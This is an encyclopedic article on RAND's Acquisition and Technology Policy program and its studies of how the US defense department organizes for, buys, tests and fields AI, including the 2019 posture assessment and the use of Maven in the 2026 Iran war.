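# RAND's Acquisition and Technology Policy Center and Its Reports on Defense AI Adoption

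## What the center is, who pays for it and how a study is made

The Acquisition and Technology Policy Program (ATP) is a research unit at RAND, a nonprofit research organization in Santa Monica, California. RAND used to call the unit a center, and older reports use that name. Its researchers advise the US Department of Defense (DoD), also called the Department of War since September 2025, on what equipment the armed forces need and how to develop, buy, test and maintain it. Officials call this whole process acquisition.

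Artificial intelligence (AI) makes several familiar acquisition problems harder. Many leading developers are commercial firms that do not depend on military orders, the software changes faster than the yearly budget cycle, and testers struggle to show how a system that learned from data will behave in new conditions. The center has studied how DoD should organize for AI, how to choose, buy and test AI systems, and whether technology firms and their engineers will work with the department.

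### RAND and its defense units

According to RAND, it began in 1946 as Project RAND, a research effort funded by the US Army Air Forces, and became an independent nonprofit in 1948. It studies health, education and infrastructure as well as defense. Its National Security Research Division (NSRD) does most of its work for the Pentagon outside the Army and the Air Force. RAND's *About NSRD* lists the division's four research programs: Acquisition and Technology Policy (ATP); International Security and Defense Policy; Navy and Marine Forces; and Personnel, Readiness, and Health. The division also operates the National Defense Research Institute (NDRI), through which DoD commissions and pays for most of the division's studies. ATP researchers therefore typically carry out a study with DoD money that comes through NDRI.

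The change from "center" to "program" is hard to date. An archived 2008 page, RAND's *National Defense Research Institute (NDRI)*, lists ATP as one of four centers, each matched to an under secretary of defense, in ATP's case the one for acquisition and technology. By July 2026 RAND was calling ATP a program. DoD's February 2021 contract announcement listed five research topics, which still included "forces and resources" and "cyber and intelligence". Neither is the name of a program today, which suggests that RAND regrouped the units after early 2021, though it may have changed the label at another time.

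The center divides its work into four areas on its web page, RAND's *Acquisition and Technology Policy Program*. Under joint force development, it has studied how to pair autonomous aircraft with crewed ones to suppress enemy air defenses. Its work on acquisition and the industrial base includes research on bid protests, the formal challenges that losing companies bring against contract awards. In technology assessment and transition, its scientists and engineers explain the trade-offs among technologies to military planners before anyone builds a prototype. The fourth area, decision support, draws on the other three. Its products include the analysis of alternatives, which compares ways to meet a military need before DoD commits to one. The page lists AI under joint force development, as something to integrate into operations and weapons, but buying and testing AI fit equally well under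 the other areas.

### Why the government uses an FFRDC

NDRI is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a privately run organization with a long-term contract to do research for a government sponsor. The model goes back to the Second World War. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a Congressional Research Service background paper (Gallo, 2026), gives flexibility in hiring as one reason for the model. Because contractors run the centers, many federal limits on pay and recruitment do not apply to them.

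The rules are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rulebook. Under section 35.017, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, an FFRDC must meet a special long-term need that neither the agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as effectively. It gets access to government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary data, that a normal contractor would not see. In exchange, it must be objective and independent, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to the sponsoring agency. The government does not intend it to use its privileged information to compete with private firms. (A 2025 rewrite, *FAR Part 35* (2025), moves these rules to their own subpart.) Acquisition research depends heavily on this access. A study of why a weapon costs too much needs the manufacturer's figures, and the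 manufacturer has good reason to keep them from a consultancy that might later bid against it.

The United States has 41 FFRDCs, which spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal year 2025, according to NCSES's *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*. Most are laboratories, but NDRI is one of ten "study and analysis centers", which produce advice rather than build things. NDRI is small. Gallo puts its federally funded spending in fiscal 2024 at $71.5 million, which covers far more than ATP, compared with $1.4 billion for the engineering center that the nonprofit MITRE runs for DoD.

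### The sponsors and the contract

A sponsor is the office that commissions and pays for a study. NDRI's sponsors are the Office of the Secretary, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands (the headquarters that direct operations in a region or a field such as cyber), the Navy, the Marine Corps, the defense agencies and the defense intelligence community. RAND says the division's recent clients include the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads DoD's work on AI; the research agency DARPA; and the under secretaries' offices for acquisition and for research.

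Their money reaches NDRI largely through one umbrella contract. GovCon Wire reported in February 2021 that the contract was worth up to $417 million and would end on December 31, 2025. DoD committed no money at the time of the award, and individual offices later placed orders under the contract. In June 2025, for example, the research and engineering office ordered two years of work for $32.4 million, according to HigherGov, a database of government contracts. By September 2025 DoD had committed about $350 million, or 84 percent of the maximum, which averages roughly $74 million a year.

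DoD did not have a successor contract ready on time, so it extended the old one by six months. USAspending, the government's spending database, now lists its end date as June 30, 2026. On July 2, DoD announced a new task order for NDRI worth $452.5 million, or $985.6 million if DoD takes up every option. *RAND NDRI Lands $452M WHS Research & Analysis Task Order* (Jamison, 2026) links the award to the 2021 contract, and the same contracting office made both, so the new order is almost certainly the replacement. The official notice, reprinted in ClearanceJobs' *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above*, gives an estimated completion date of August 1, 2026, a month after the award. That date is probably a misprint, because NDRI would need about six years to use up the order at its 2024 rate of spending.

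### From question to publication

A study usually starts with a question from a sponsor. RAND says its topics are "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests". For instance, DoD set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in 2018 to spread AI across the department, and JAIC sponsored the RAND center's 2019 assessment of DoD's position in AI.

The sponsor and the research team then agree on the study's questions, methods, deadline and products. DoD must approve all FFRDC work before it goes on contract. The study must also fit under a yearly cap, set by Congress, on the staff-years that DoD's FFRDCs may spend on work for the department. DoD divides the total among them. Gallo cites a 2018 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, in which DoD officials described demand as far above the cap. Some studies therefore wait for a later year.

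The team then collects its evidence, which in this field comes mostly from interviews, documents, program data, surveys and wargames. RAND's internal rules, the *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis*, date from 1997 and took their present form in 2022. Reviewers apply them at the project's start, during the research and to the draft. The early checks matter because a reviewer who finds at the end that a survey asked the wrong people can do little except ask the team to describe the study's limitations more frankly. The draft's reviewers are not members of the team. Some work at RAND and some outside it, and the acknowledgments often name them.

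Before RAND releases a report written for DoD, the sponsor and the Pentagon's prepublication office commonly review it for security. Most RAND research is unclassified and free on its website. When part of a study relies on classified or otherwise restricted material, RAND can publish the main text and give an annex only to the government. Outside readers then see recommendations without all of the evidence for them.

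The page headed "About This Report" near the front of a report, or "Preface" in older ones, identifies the office that sponsored the research and the unit that conducted it. If the unit is the "Acquisition and Technology Policy Center" or "Program", the research was done by ATP. "Project AIR FORCE" and "Arroyo Center" are RAND's separate FFRDCs for the Air Force and the Army, and both publish on military AI, as does a RAND center concerned with artificial general intelligence. The division's name is not enough to identify ATP's work, because three other programs share it. The same page often lists all of NDRI's sponsors, from the Joint Staff to the Marine Corps, which readers can easily mistake for a list of those who paid for the study. If the page doesn't mention NDRI, the money probably came from outside the FFRDC, for example from a foundation, an allied government or RAND's own funds.

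### Sponsorship and independence

The center often examines the performance of the offices that pay for its work. Those offices choose most of the questions and control much of the evidence, since researchers need permission from someone in the department to interview program managers or read test reports. In 2008, the board that oversaw NDRI's research program consisted of representatives of its main DoD sponsors. None of this shows that any particular finding is slanted. It is more likely to affect what gets studied. A sponsor that asks how to buy AI faster will get an answer to that question, but researchers may never examine whether it should buy a given system at all.

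RAND's answer rests on peer review, its nonprofit status and the FFRDC rules. Peer review can catch a faulty method or a recommendation that does not follow from the findings. RAND's standards also require teams to disclose their sources of support, assumptions and limitations, so a careful reader can see where a sponsor's interest lies. But RAND selects the reviewers. They cannot supply data the department withheld, and by the time they read a draft, it is too late to commission a different study.

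As a nonprofit, RAND has no shareholders and sells no weapons or software that its advice could favor. It still has to pay salaries, though, and NDRI's depend on orders from DoD. RAND can choose some of its own subjects because it uses gifts and what it calls a "modest endowment" to fund projects too new or too urgent to attract a client. The staff cap may also help NDRI stay independent, although this is an inference. If demand exceeds what NDRI can supply, losing one annoyed office would hurt it less than it would hurt a consultancy short of work.

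The conflict-of-interest rules work best against bias toward a supplier. Gallo reports that GAO checked all five of DoD's study and analysis centers in 2019 and found that their policies met federal and departmental requirements. That is reassuring about RAND's relations with suppliers, such as an AI company whose product it evaluates. It has little bearing on RAND's relations with DoD, where the regulation encourages closeness by calling for long-term ties, familiarity with the sponsor's needs and full disclosure to the sponsor.

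Competition for the contract might also encourage good work. But RAND's public description of FFRDCs as "continually assessed and competed" is misleading about competition in NDRI's case. USAspending lists the 2020 contract as "not competed", with a single offer, and federal law exempts FFRDC contracts from the usual requirement for open competition. DoD does review its FFRDCs before renewing them, and GAO found in 2008 that those reviews had become more thorough. A Defense Science Board task force argued in 1997 that the lack of competition for much FFRDC work was unjustified, and trade groups for private contractors, who would gain from a change, have long agreed. The Department of Energy's experience gives these critics only modest support. After it began putting its laboratory contracts out to bid, it reported that in most cases the new operators had not outperformed the old ones.

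In 2022 GAO found that the Pentagon office in charge of the FFRDC program had no yearly access to information on the centers' performance or effectiveness. GAO recommended that sponsoring offices report this every year, and in May 2026 Gallo still listed such a requirement among the steps Congress could take. Without such reporting, evidence that a study changed anything has to come from laws, budgets, directives and the department's later decisions.

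## Organizing the Pentagon for AI: the 2019 assessment and what followed

In the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2019, the annual defense policy law, Congress told the secretary of defense to make one senior official responsible for coordinating AI across the department. Section 238(e) gave that official a year to study the technology, consult experts, and recommend how DoD should organize itself, recruit talent, share data and invest. In December 2018 JAIC's director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, asked NDRI for an independent assessment on similar questions. In the center's resulting report, *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2019) found that DoD was "significantly challenged" on every dimension they examined.

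The law asked for a review of DoD's "competitiveness" in AI. The congressional staffers who drafted the section told the researchers that they wanted an internal review of whether DoD was set up to build and buy the technology, although the wording suggests a comparison with China. The researchers therefore examined how well DoD could build or buy AI, test it, put it into service and maintain it "at scale", meaning to its full potential across the department rather than in isolated pilots.

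### Design of the study

The team had about nine months. It held 59 interviews in DoD, nine in other federal bodies, 25 in industry and nine at universities. The companies included Amazon, Microsoft, Lockheed Martin and Palantir, as well as hospitals and investment banks. The researchers chose hospitals because, like DoD, they rely on a patchwork of computer systems from different contractors, and banks because they use AI for a similarly wide range of tasks.

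Six historical case studies supplemented the interviews. They covered DoD's earlier experience with AI, software, cyber operations and drones; its "offset" strategy of countering larger forces with better technology; and Big Safari, an Air Force program known for buying specialized aircraft quickly. The team also analyzed DoD's AI spending program by program, in an annex that RAND did not release publicly.

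The interviews are good evidence of the obstacles that officials and engineers saw, but weaker evidence of how common each obstacle was, because access partly determined who took part and the team asked different people different questions. The list of organizations includes only one combatant command, Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies, and none of the headquarters that direct combat in a region.

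The team sorted its evidence into six dimensions. Organization covers strategy, money and who has authority over whom. Advancement covers research, prototyping and testing. Adoption covers buying, fielding and maintaining systems, and changing tactics or office routines to suit them. Innovation covers DoD's culture and its ability to bring in outside ideas. Data includes the computers and networks that hold it and the rules for sharing it. Talent covers hiring, keeping and developing staff. But the researchers discussed advancement and adoption together, because developers keep revising an AI system after its first use and may have to retrain it every few days.

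### Three classes of AI and a forecast

Tarraf and colleagues divided military AI into three classes by four factors: how far DoD controls the system's surroundings, how much data and computing power is available, how fast the system must work, and how much harm a failure would cause.

Enterprise AI is used for office work, such as managing finances, personnel or health records. Its surroundings are stable, and staff can usually undo a mistake. Operational AI is used in combat, where an enemy is trying to defeat it, communications may fail and errors can kill. The team's examples include the Patriot air defense system and the Navy's Aegis combat system. Mission-support AI falls between the two and includes logistics planning and Project Maven, which helps analysts find objects in drone video. The drones filmed in war zones, but DoD processed the video in the United States.

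The researchers then estimated when DoD could expect to use new AI at scale if it invested steadily from 2019. *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2021), a short summary of the study, gives estimates of up to five years for enterprise AI, five to ten for most mission-support AI and more than ten for most operational AI. The researchers expected some individual systems to arrive sooner.

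They were cautious because deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress, produced systems that were easy to fool and that engineers had to handcraft for each task. Commercial developers also had different goals from the military's. Developers of search software, for instance, favor precision, the share of flagged items that are correct. An analyst looking for missile launchers in satellite images cares more about recall, the share of all the launchers that the software finds. The analyst can dismiss a false alarm but may never look at a launcher that the software missed.

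### What the team found

DoD's 2018 AI strategy aimed to transform the whole department but set no baselines or metrics for measuring progress. JAIC was supposed to lead the transformation, and DoD had told its components to coordinate with JAIC on any AI initiative worth more than $15 million a year. But JAIC could not direct the components' spending or stop a project that conflicted with the strategy. Many interviewees did not know what JAIC was for, and the researchers suspected that DoD had not decided on its purpose.

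The services' own AI organizations had little more authority. The Army's plan focused on combat and the Air Force's on data and infrastructure. A captain was co-leading the Air Force's AI team, which the researchers took as a sign that the service was not seriously trying to centralize.

Tarraf and colleagues wrote that verification, validation, testing and evaluation (VVT&E) was "nowhere close" to ensuring the performance and safety of AI. VVT&E is the work of showing that a system meets its specification and does its job safely. Mathematical proofs did not scale to large systems, and simulations could leave out whatever later caused a failure. With machine learning, testers also had to check the training data. Some companies instead relied on monitoring a system as it ran. That works only if operators notice trouble early, can tolerate the damage and can switch the system off, and in combat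 they may be unable to do any of these.

DoD's data were poor too. Leaders sometimes received different values for the same figure from different systems. In the team's example, an Army database might list the number of tanks at a base without indicating whether the count included broken ones. DoD also had no job classification for AI workers, so it had trouble tracking those it employed. It offered long careers with fixed steps, but AI specialists expected to change roles or employers every two to four years.

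### The 11 recommendations

The team's main recommendation, S-1, was to match authority and resources to the task of spreading AI. They offered two ways to do this.

One was to give JAIC power over the services' AI budgets and staff. This would probably have required Congress to pass a law and reverse its recent approach. In a reform that took effect in 2018, Congress had deliberately moved authority over purchasing from the secretary's office back to the services.

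The other option required no new law. Each service would create or strengthen a central AI organization, and JAIC's director would chair a council with one AI leader from each service. The council could coordinate plans, but only the deputy secretary could order a service to comply. Under either option, the deputy secretary would hear from JAIC's director at least once a year in DoD's top management forum.

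The evidence for centralizing was weaker than the evidence that something was wrong. It came from management literature and industry interviews, including one with a person who thought that decentralizing too early would have hurt their organization. The researchers conceded that DoD is more like a conglomerate than a large company, because its services have a long history of independence.

Four further recommendations dealt with planning and oversight. JAIC and each service's AI organization should write their own five-year plans, with baselines and metrics. JAIC should also lead regular reviews of AI spending across DoD and hold a regular workshop for the technical leads of DoD's AI programs. The team advised JAIC to devote its first plan to enterprise AI. Enterprise AI was less exciting than combat AI but more likely to succeed, and it would build the data systems that combat uses would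 later need.

The team wanted JAIC to coordinate work with industry and universities on better testing methods, and DoD to budget for VVT&E in every AI project. It also urged all DoD agencies to connect developers with users, for example through experimental military units that would try out prototypes. It recommended that DoD collect, protect and share its data more systematically, and consider releasing some to outside researchers. Finally, it recommended that DoD let AI specialists move more easily between DoD, industry and universities, and that it be more open about their work.

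### JAIC as both sponsor and subject

JAIC paid for the 2019 study, which recommended strengthening JAIC. The trade publication Breaking Defense noted this when RAND released the report that December, and added that RAND is not known for challenging the basic premises of DoD's questions. The study partly supports that view. The researchers assumed from the start that DoD should spread AI throughout the department. They left out ethics on the sponsor's guidance, because an advisory board was already drafting principles. They also shared parts of their framework with JAIC during progress reviews.

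Still, the report's findings suggest it was not written to please JAIC. Tarraf and colleagues called JAIC's mission too vague to plan around and warned that isolated "pet projects" were a typical way for such efforts to fail. They said they had no basis for judging whether JAIC needed more money, and asked instead for longer commitments. One of their two options left JAIC without power over the services, and they expected its role to shrink, and perhaps end, once AI had spread.

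GAO, which had no stake in JAIC, later found a similar problem. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reported that DoD had still not issued guidance defining its organizations' responsibilities when they worked together on AI. This finding supports the team's diagnosis, though not necessarily its preference for central control.

### What Congress and DoD did

Dana Deasy, DoD's chief information officer and Shanahan's superior, welcomed the report as a "thorough and thoughtful critique". JAIC was already growing. It had started with $93 million, and DoD requested $268 million for fiscal 2020, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon lacks tools, support to scale AI, says RAND report*.

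In the fiscal 2021 NDAA, Congress had JAIC's director report to the deputy secretary instead of the chief information officer. It also let the director award up to $75 million in new contracts a year. Both changes raised JAIC's standing, as the RAND team had wanted, but neither was quite what the team had proposed. Congress did not give JAIC power over the services' budgets or staff. The team had mentioned a direct line to the deputy secretary only as an idea among interviewees, and it had not recommended contracting power. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created in the same 2019 law, had also urged a more senior reporting line. RAND's study may have added to the pressure, but Congress could well have acted without it.

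DoD replaced JAIC with CDAO in 2022, and CDAO at first reported directly to the deputy secretary, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). A CDAO Council followed in 2022 or 2023, according to CDAO's timeline. It was much like the council that the RAND team had proposed for JAIC.

In August 2025 DoD made CDAO report to the under secretary for research and engineering, one level lower than before. Some analysts warned that this could bury its work. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, replied in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the office could now move faster and concentrate on delivering AI. That may be true of CDAO's own products, but the problem in 2019 was that JAIC lacked authority over AI products elsewhere in DoD. CDAO did gain authority over one program in March 2026, when the deputy secretary gave it full oversight of Maven, a responsibility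 it had shared with an intelligence agency, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.

GAO's follow-up records are the best public evidence of how DoD has responded to several of RAND's other recommendations, because some of GAO's own recommendations overlap with RAND's. DoD agreed with all seven of GAO's 2022 recommendations, and GAO has since closed six. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) adds an audit of the AI workforce.

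| 2019 recommendation | Later action | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Give JAIC more authority | Congress raised its reporting line and let it award contracts | Plausible: Congress had required the study, but the AI commission gave similar advice |
| Set up a council with the services | DoD created the CDAO Council | Resemblance only |
| Write plans with baselines and metrics | DoD issued a strategy in 2023 and guidance on performance measures in 2024 | Weak: GAO counts both as answers to its own advice |
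| Review AI spending across DoD | DoD drew up a plan for an inventory of AI projects and budgets | Weak: the White House budget office asked for a plan after GAO had recommended one |
| Widen access to talent | DoD planned hiring pilots, but by September 2025 had not shown that it had fully identified its AI workforce | Weak: DoD was responding to GAO |

DoD took several steps that the RAND team had advised, but the public record mostly links those steps to other advisers. The 2019 report could still have had a less visible influence, since officials and auditors could have read it.

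DoD still has not issued guidance on who is responsible for what in joint AI work. This is the only GAO recommendation still open, and the one closest to RAND's main concern. In August 2026, officials expected to finish the guidance by April 2027, more than seven years after the RAND team described the confusion.

GAO's October 2026 report shows the same weaknesses in "responsible AI", DoD's program for making AI safe and trustworthy. Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reported that by February 2026, CDAO had filled only three of ten positions authorized for this work. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) gives more of GAO's findings. The council that coordinates the program did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. During that gap, Air Force officials had trouble learning what other parts of DoD were doing, much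 as researchers and developers had in 2019. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the program's 2022 plan were incomplete.

DoD agreed to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, although CDAO officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during their reorganization. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering DoD to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on collaboration and the AI workforce. The RAND team had not studied ethics, but its advice and GAO's both concern unclear responsibilities and a shortage of skilled people.

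### The forecast and the Iran war

The 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran is a test of the team's forecast. US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), and carried out about 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Their planners used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that grew out of Project Maven and had incorporated Anthropic's language model, Claude.

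The Decoder, drawing on the *Washington Post* and the *Guardian*, reported that the system suggested and ranked hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates, recommended weapons and assessed the legal grounds for a strike. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, credit Maven and Claude with generating all of the roughly 1,000 targets of the first day, but the newspaper accounts do not attribute every target to them.

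This was mission-support AI, the class in which Tarraf and colleagues had put Project Maven. The newer system does far more, but it still gives information and advice to people at headquarters and does not steer missiles or fire weapons. It resembles operational AI in that a wrong target can kill civilians and the pace was very fast. Craig Jones, a scholar of war at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that strikes of that speed and volume would have been almost impossible without AI. The class names can obscure this risk, since a system that only advises can do as much harm as one inside a weapon if staff have little time to question its advice.

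If the war use was mission-support AI, the forecast has held up well so far. The war began a little over six years after the report, within the forecast window of five to ten years. By September all US combatant commands were using Maven, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), and DoD was extending it to logistics and budgeting. This use is well beyond a pilot, though perhaps not yet full scale. Stanley (2026), the head of CDAO, told Congress in May that the remaining question was how to extend such AI to more than three million users. This evidence cannot contradict the forecast for operational AI, whose ten years end at the close of 2029. A reader who puts more weight on the stakes than on the human decision could classify Maven as operational AI, which would mean that operational AI was used in a major war years earlier than forecast.

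The team was less successful at predicting how the technology would develop. It described AI that engineers had to build separately for each task, whereas one language model can handle many tasks. The researchers had warned that breakthroughs are hard to predict, and language models helped mission-support AI catch up with enterprise AI, which the team had expected to come first. CDAO launched a generative AI service for all of DoD's military, civilian and contract staff only after its August 2025 move, more than five years after the report.

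Testing did not catch up in the same way. Kane and Chaudhry argue that DoD has added AI suppliers faster than it has added the staff and facilities to evaluate their models. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that critics of the campaign blame overreliance on AI for targeting errors and unnecessary civilian deaths. Whether or not the critics are right about particular strikes, DoD used AI at this scale before it had built the testing capacity that the 2019 team considered essential.

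## Choosing, buying and testing AI and autonomous systems

Between 2024 and 2026, RAND published reports on how DoD can choose problems for AI, judge whether the technology suits them, buy systems and get them into use. RAND credits ATP in its catalogue entry for a study of failed AI projects. It lists its reports on influence activities, requirements and drones under the National Security Research Division without naming a program, and its web page for a report on reinforcement learning names no unit. These are ATP's usual subjects, so the center probably produced all five reports, but only the attribution of the study of failed projects is certain.

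### Choosing the problem

RAND's *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024) draws on interviews with 65 data scientists and engineers from industry and universities, all with at least five years' experience building AI models. It sorts their accounts of failure into five root causes.

One cause of failure was misunderstanding between managers and engineers. In an example quoted in ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?*, managers ask for an algorithm to set a product's price. They want the price that earns the most profit, but engineers who do not know the business may look for the price that sells the most units. The resulting model is of no use to the managers, even if it finds that price correctly.

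Missing data was another cause. An online store may record which links its customers click but not what else was on the screen, so a model cannot learn what they passed over. Some organizations lacked the infrastructure to run a finished model outside the test environment. Others chased the newest technology, and some interviewees' teams had to apply AI to data that a few if-then rules could have handled. In the remaining cases, the problem was too hard for AI, but sales pitches had led managers to expect that AI could solve it.

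The researchers advised leaders to choose lasting problems and to commit each product team to one for at least a year. Nobody can predict how long a team will need to explore its data, yet many leaders expected results in weeks. Interviewees also complained about rigid versions of agile development, in which teams work in short, fixed periods called sprints.

The advice is sensible, but the interviews are clearly biased. Engineers are well placed to see a manager's mistakes and less likely to volunteer their own, so the study is weak evidence that leadership causes more failures than engineering does. The industry interviews also concerned commercial work, so their lessons apply to DoD by analogy. The analogy is fair for data, since the 2019 team had found DoD's records inconsistent and hard to share.

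### The "80 percent" figure

The best-known number in the report comes from outside estimates. *AI Apocalypse*, a blog post about the report, quotes the sentence: "By some estimates, more than 80 percent of AI projects fail." The researchers added that this was twice the failure rate of other corporate IT projects. They could not have calculated such a rate themselves, because they interviewed people about failures and did not count how many projects in a sample had failed.

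The estimate may come from surveys of executives. *Want your company's A.I. project to succeed?* (Kahn, 2022) mentions several in which business leaders put the failure rate between 83 and 92 percent. The article profiles the head of a company that sells AI software by promising quick financial results, and Kahn cites the surveys as evidence that AI often earns less than companies expect. A project can earn less than expected even if the software works as its engineers intended.

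ITPro correctly described the 80 percent figure as research "cited by RAND", but Tom's Hardware's *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail* credited it to RAND's own research. By 2026 the business website MyBusinessFuture was reporting a rate of 80.3 percent from a RAND "meta-analysis" of 65 AI initiatives, apparently mistaking the interviewees for projects. Another 2026 post credited RAND with a study of 2,400 projects, which does not match this report. Sneider's *The AI Failure Pattern Library* (2026) attributes a sample of that size to Pertama Partners. The figure is therefore weak evidence about companies and no evidence about DoD.

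### Judging technical fit

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The program tries different actions, usually in a simulation, receives a score for the results and gradually comes to favor actions that score well. Programs trained this way have beaten world experts at complex strategy games. *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems* (Bunch, Hou and colleagues, 2024) considers what could go wrong if DoD used the technique to help commanders run a military campaign. It calls such applications "broad" because many steps lead to a few decisions with large consequences.

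Broader tasks require more data. For example, a task with ten options at each step has 100 possible sequences after two steps and a million after six. A program does not have to try them all, but it needs enough practice to learn which early choices lead to good results. A game provides that practice easily, with fixed rules and a clear winner. For a campaign, developers would have to build a much larger simulation and define precisely what counts as success, and the program would also learn any errors in the simulation.

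Distrust also grows, because a logistics officer can check a suggested convoy route against experience, but nobody can readily check a plan that combines thousands of such choices, especially if the software cannot explain them. Bunch and colleagues concluded that this distrust might restrict reinforcement learning to processes that people already carry out. That would remove much of its appeal, since supporters hope it will find strategies people would miss.

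The researchers found proposed solutions to individual problems, but none that dealt with all the problems a broad military application would probably face. They advised DoD to start by using narrow AI on smaller problems, which would carry less risk and could later help train broader systems. They also advised that, before relying on reinforcement learning, DoD establish where it improves on existing technology.

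This advice applies only partly to today's agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks with many steps. A language model has broad knowledge from its general training, so DoD does not need to build a new training set for every use. Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve these models, but it works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics or programming. A campaign plan cannot be checked that way before the campaign. The point about trust applies better, because an agent's explanation of its plan may be convincing but wrong.

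Maven is a useful test of Bunch and colleagues' recommendation to start narrow. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, cites an intelligence official's figures for Maven's effect on targeting. Staff had processed fewer than 100 targets a day. Computer vision, which identifies objects in images, raised that to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000. Maven did start narrow, years before the recommendation, but its later breadth came largely from a general model that a company had trained for other purposes.

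At 5,000 targets a day, staff together process one about every 17 seconds around the clock. How much of an agent's work people have time to check is therefore a better measure of its breadth than how many different tasks the model can do. DoD is now moving toward broader uses. The Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued on January 9, includes a project to develop agents for work ranging from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

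### Buying generative AI for influence activities

DoD calls its efforts to change what foreign audiences think and do "influence activities." RAND's *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities*, a summary of a longer 2025 report, covers how DoD should buy AI for this work. The Irregular Warfare Technical Support Directorate, a DoD office that develops tools for irregular warfare, sponsored the research, according to The Sociable's *Pentagon looks to acquire generative AI for influence activities* (2025). The researchers interviewed 18 experts and held a workshop for 24 people from DoD's influence organizations, according to the Information Professionals Association's *RAND Report Recommends Plan for DOD Influence Activities to Leverage Generative AI*.

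The full report describes many possible uses. A unit might test messages on a chatbot that stands in for a foreign audience, or imitate an enemy commander's voice as part of an effort to secure a surrender. Units were already buying tools, but piecemeal and by several routes. RAND compared four:

| Route | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| DoD's software acquisition pathway | Adapts to changing requirements | Still slow, and needs a program office |
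| Flexible contracts, such as "other transactions" | Attract firms that rarely work for DoD | Less transparent, and hard to turn into a regular program |
| Partnerships with outside experts | Ease the move from prototype to use | Partners may have other priorities or demand too many data rights |
| Buying commercial tools with operating funds | Quick, with few approvals | Duplicate purchases and yearly renewals |

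Each purchase can make sense for the unit that makes it, but together they leave DoD with duplicate tools and no common design. The researchers therefore called for oversight from the top. Under their framework, DoD or CDAO should buy tools that many organizations can use, such as ChatGPT. A unit should buy its own specialized tools, such as Ghost Machine, which the Army developed to deceive and influence enemy soldiers. The Pentagon's information operations policy office would encourage the services to define their needs together and share infrastructure.

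The study's design is good enough to show that users run into duplication and confusion, but not how much these cost or whether the savings from more central oversight would outweigh the added delay. The workshop participants also belonged to organizations that would benefit from the investment RAND recommended. But RAND's *Acquiring Publicly Available Information Analytic Tools in a Proprietary Marketplace*, which its Arroyo Center produced for a different sponsor, the Army, described similarly disconnected buying of tools for analyzing public information.

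The researchers also warned that AI could magnify a bad decision, for example by reaching the wrong audience, harming civilians or damaging US credibility. They recommended rules for using AI-generated material, but they mainly studied how to buy the tools, not whether influence campaigns work well enough to justify them. A month after RAND released the report, The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) described a document in which Special Operations Command sought AI to influence foreign audiences and "suppress dissenting arguments". This does not show that the command was following RAND's advice.

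DoD's later choices partly fit the framework. Its department-wide service, GenAI.mil, provides general models centrally, as RAND had suggested for broad tools. But DoD's January strategy also favored competition among small teams over central planning, and that competition could produce more of the duplication the researchers had criticized.

### From prototype to regular use

DoD normally starts a major program with a requirement, a formal statement of what a system must do. Critics have long called its joint process for approving requirements slow. *Integrating Innovation into U.S. Department of War Requirements Reform* (Mignano, Consaul and colleagues, 2026) examines how DoD's many innovation organizations could fit into a reformed process. These organizations need freedom to experiment, but unless someone plans for what comes next, a successful prototype may go unused because it has no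 budget, maintenance staff or permanent owner.

The team proposed a "separate-but-connected" arrangement. Innovation organizations would keep their independence but provide a standard package of user feedback, performance data and cost estimates when they handed off a project. DoD would agree in advance on the criteria and acceptable risks for each handoff, set up a body to coordinate handoffs and provide predictable funding after the prototype stage. The team also wanted DoD to judge innovation by whether forces adopted and sustained the results.

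AI complicates the handoff because a supplier may replace the model soon afterward. Performance data for the old version may then be of little use in judging the new one. The package would therefore also need to include the tests, so that the new owner could repeat them.

### Fielding drones

*Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from RAND's earlier drone research. It mainly argues that large numbers of "attritable" drones, which commanders can accept losing, could help US forces deter or defeat a bigger opponent. Such drones cost a tiny fraction of the price of a traditional military system and do their part of the mission well enough. But DoD would have to change its training, organization, facilities and policies as well as its equipment, and become more willing to experiment.

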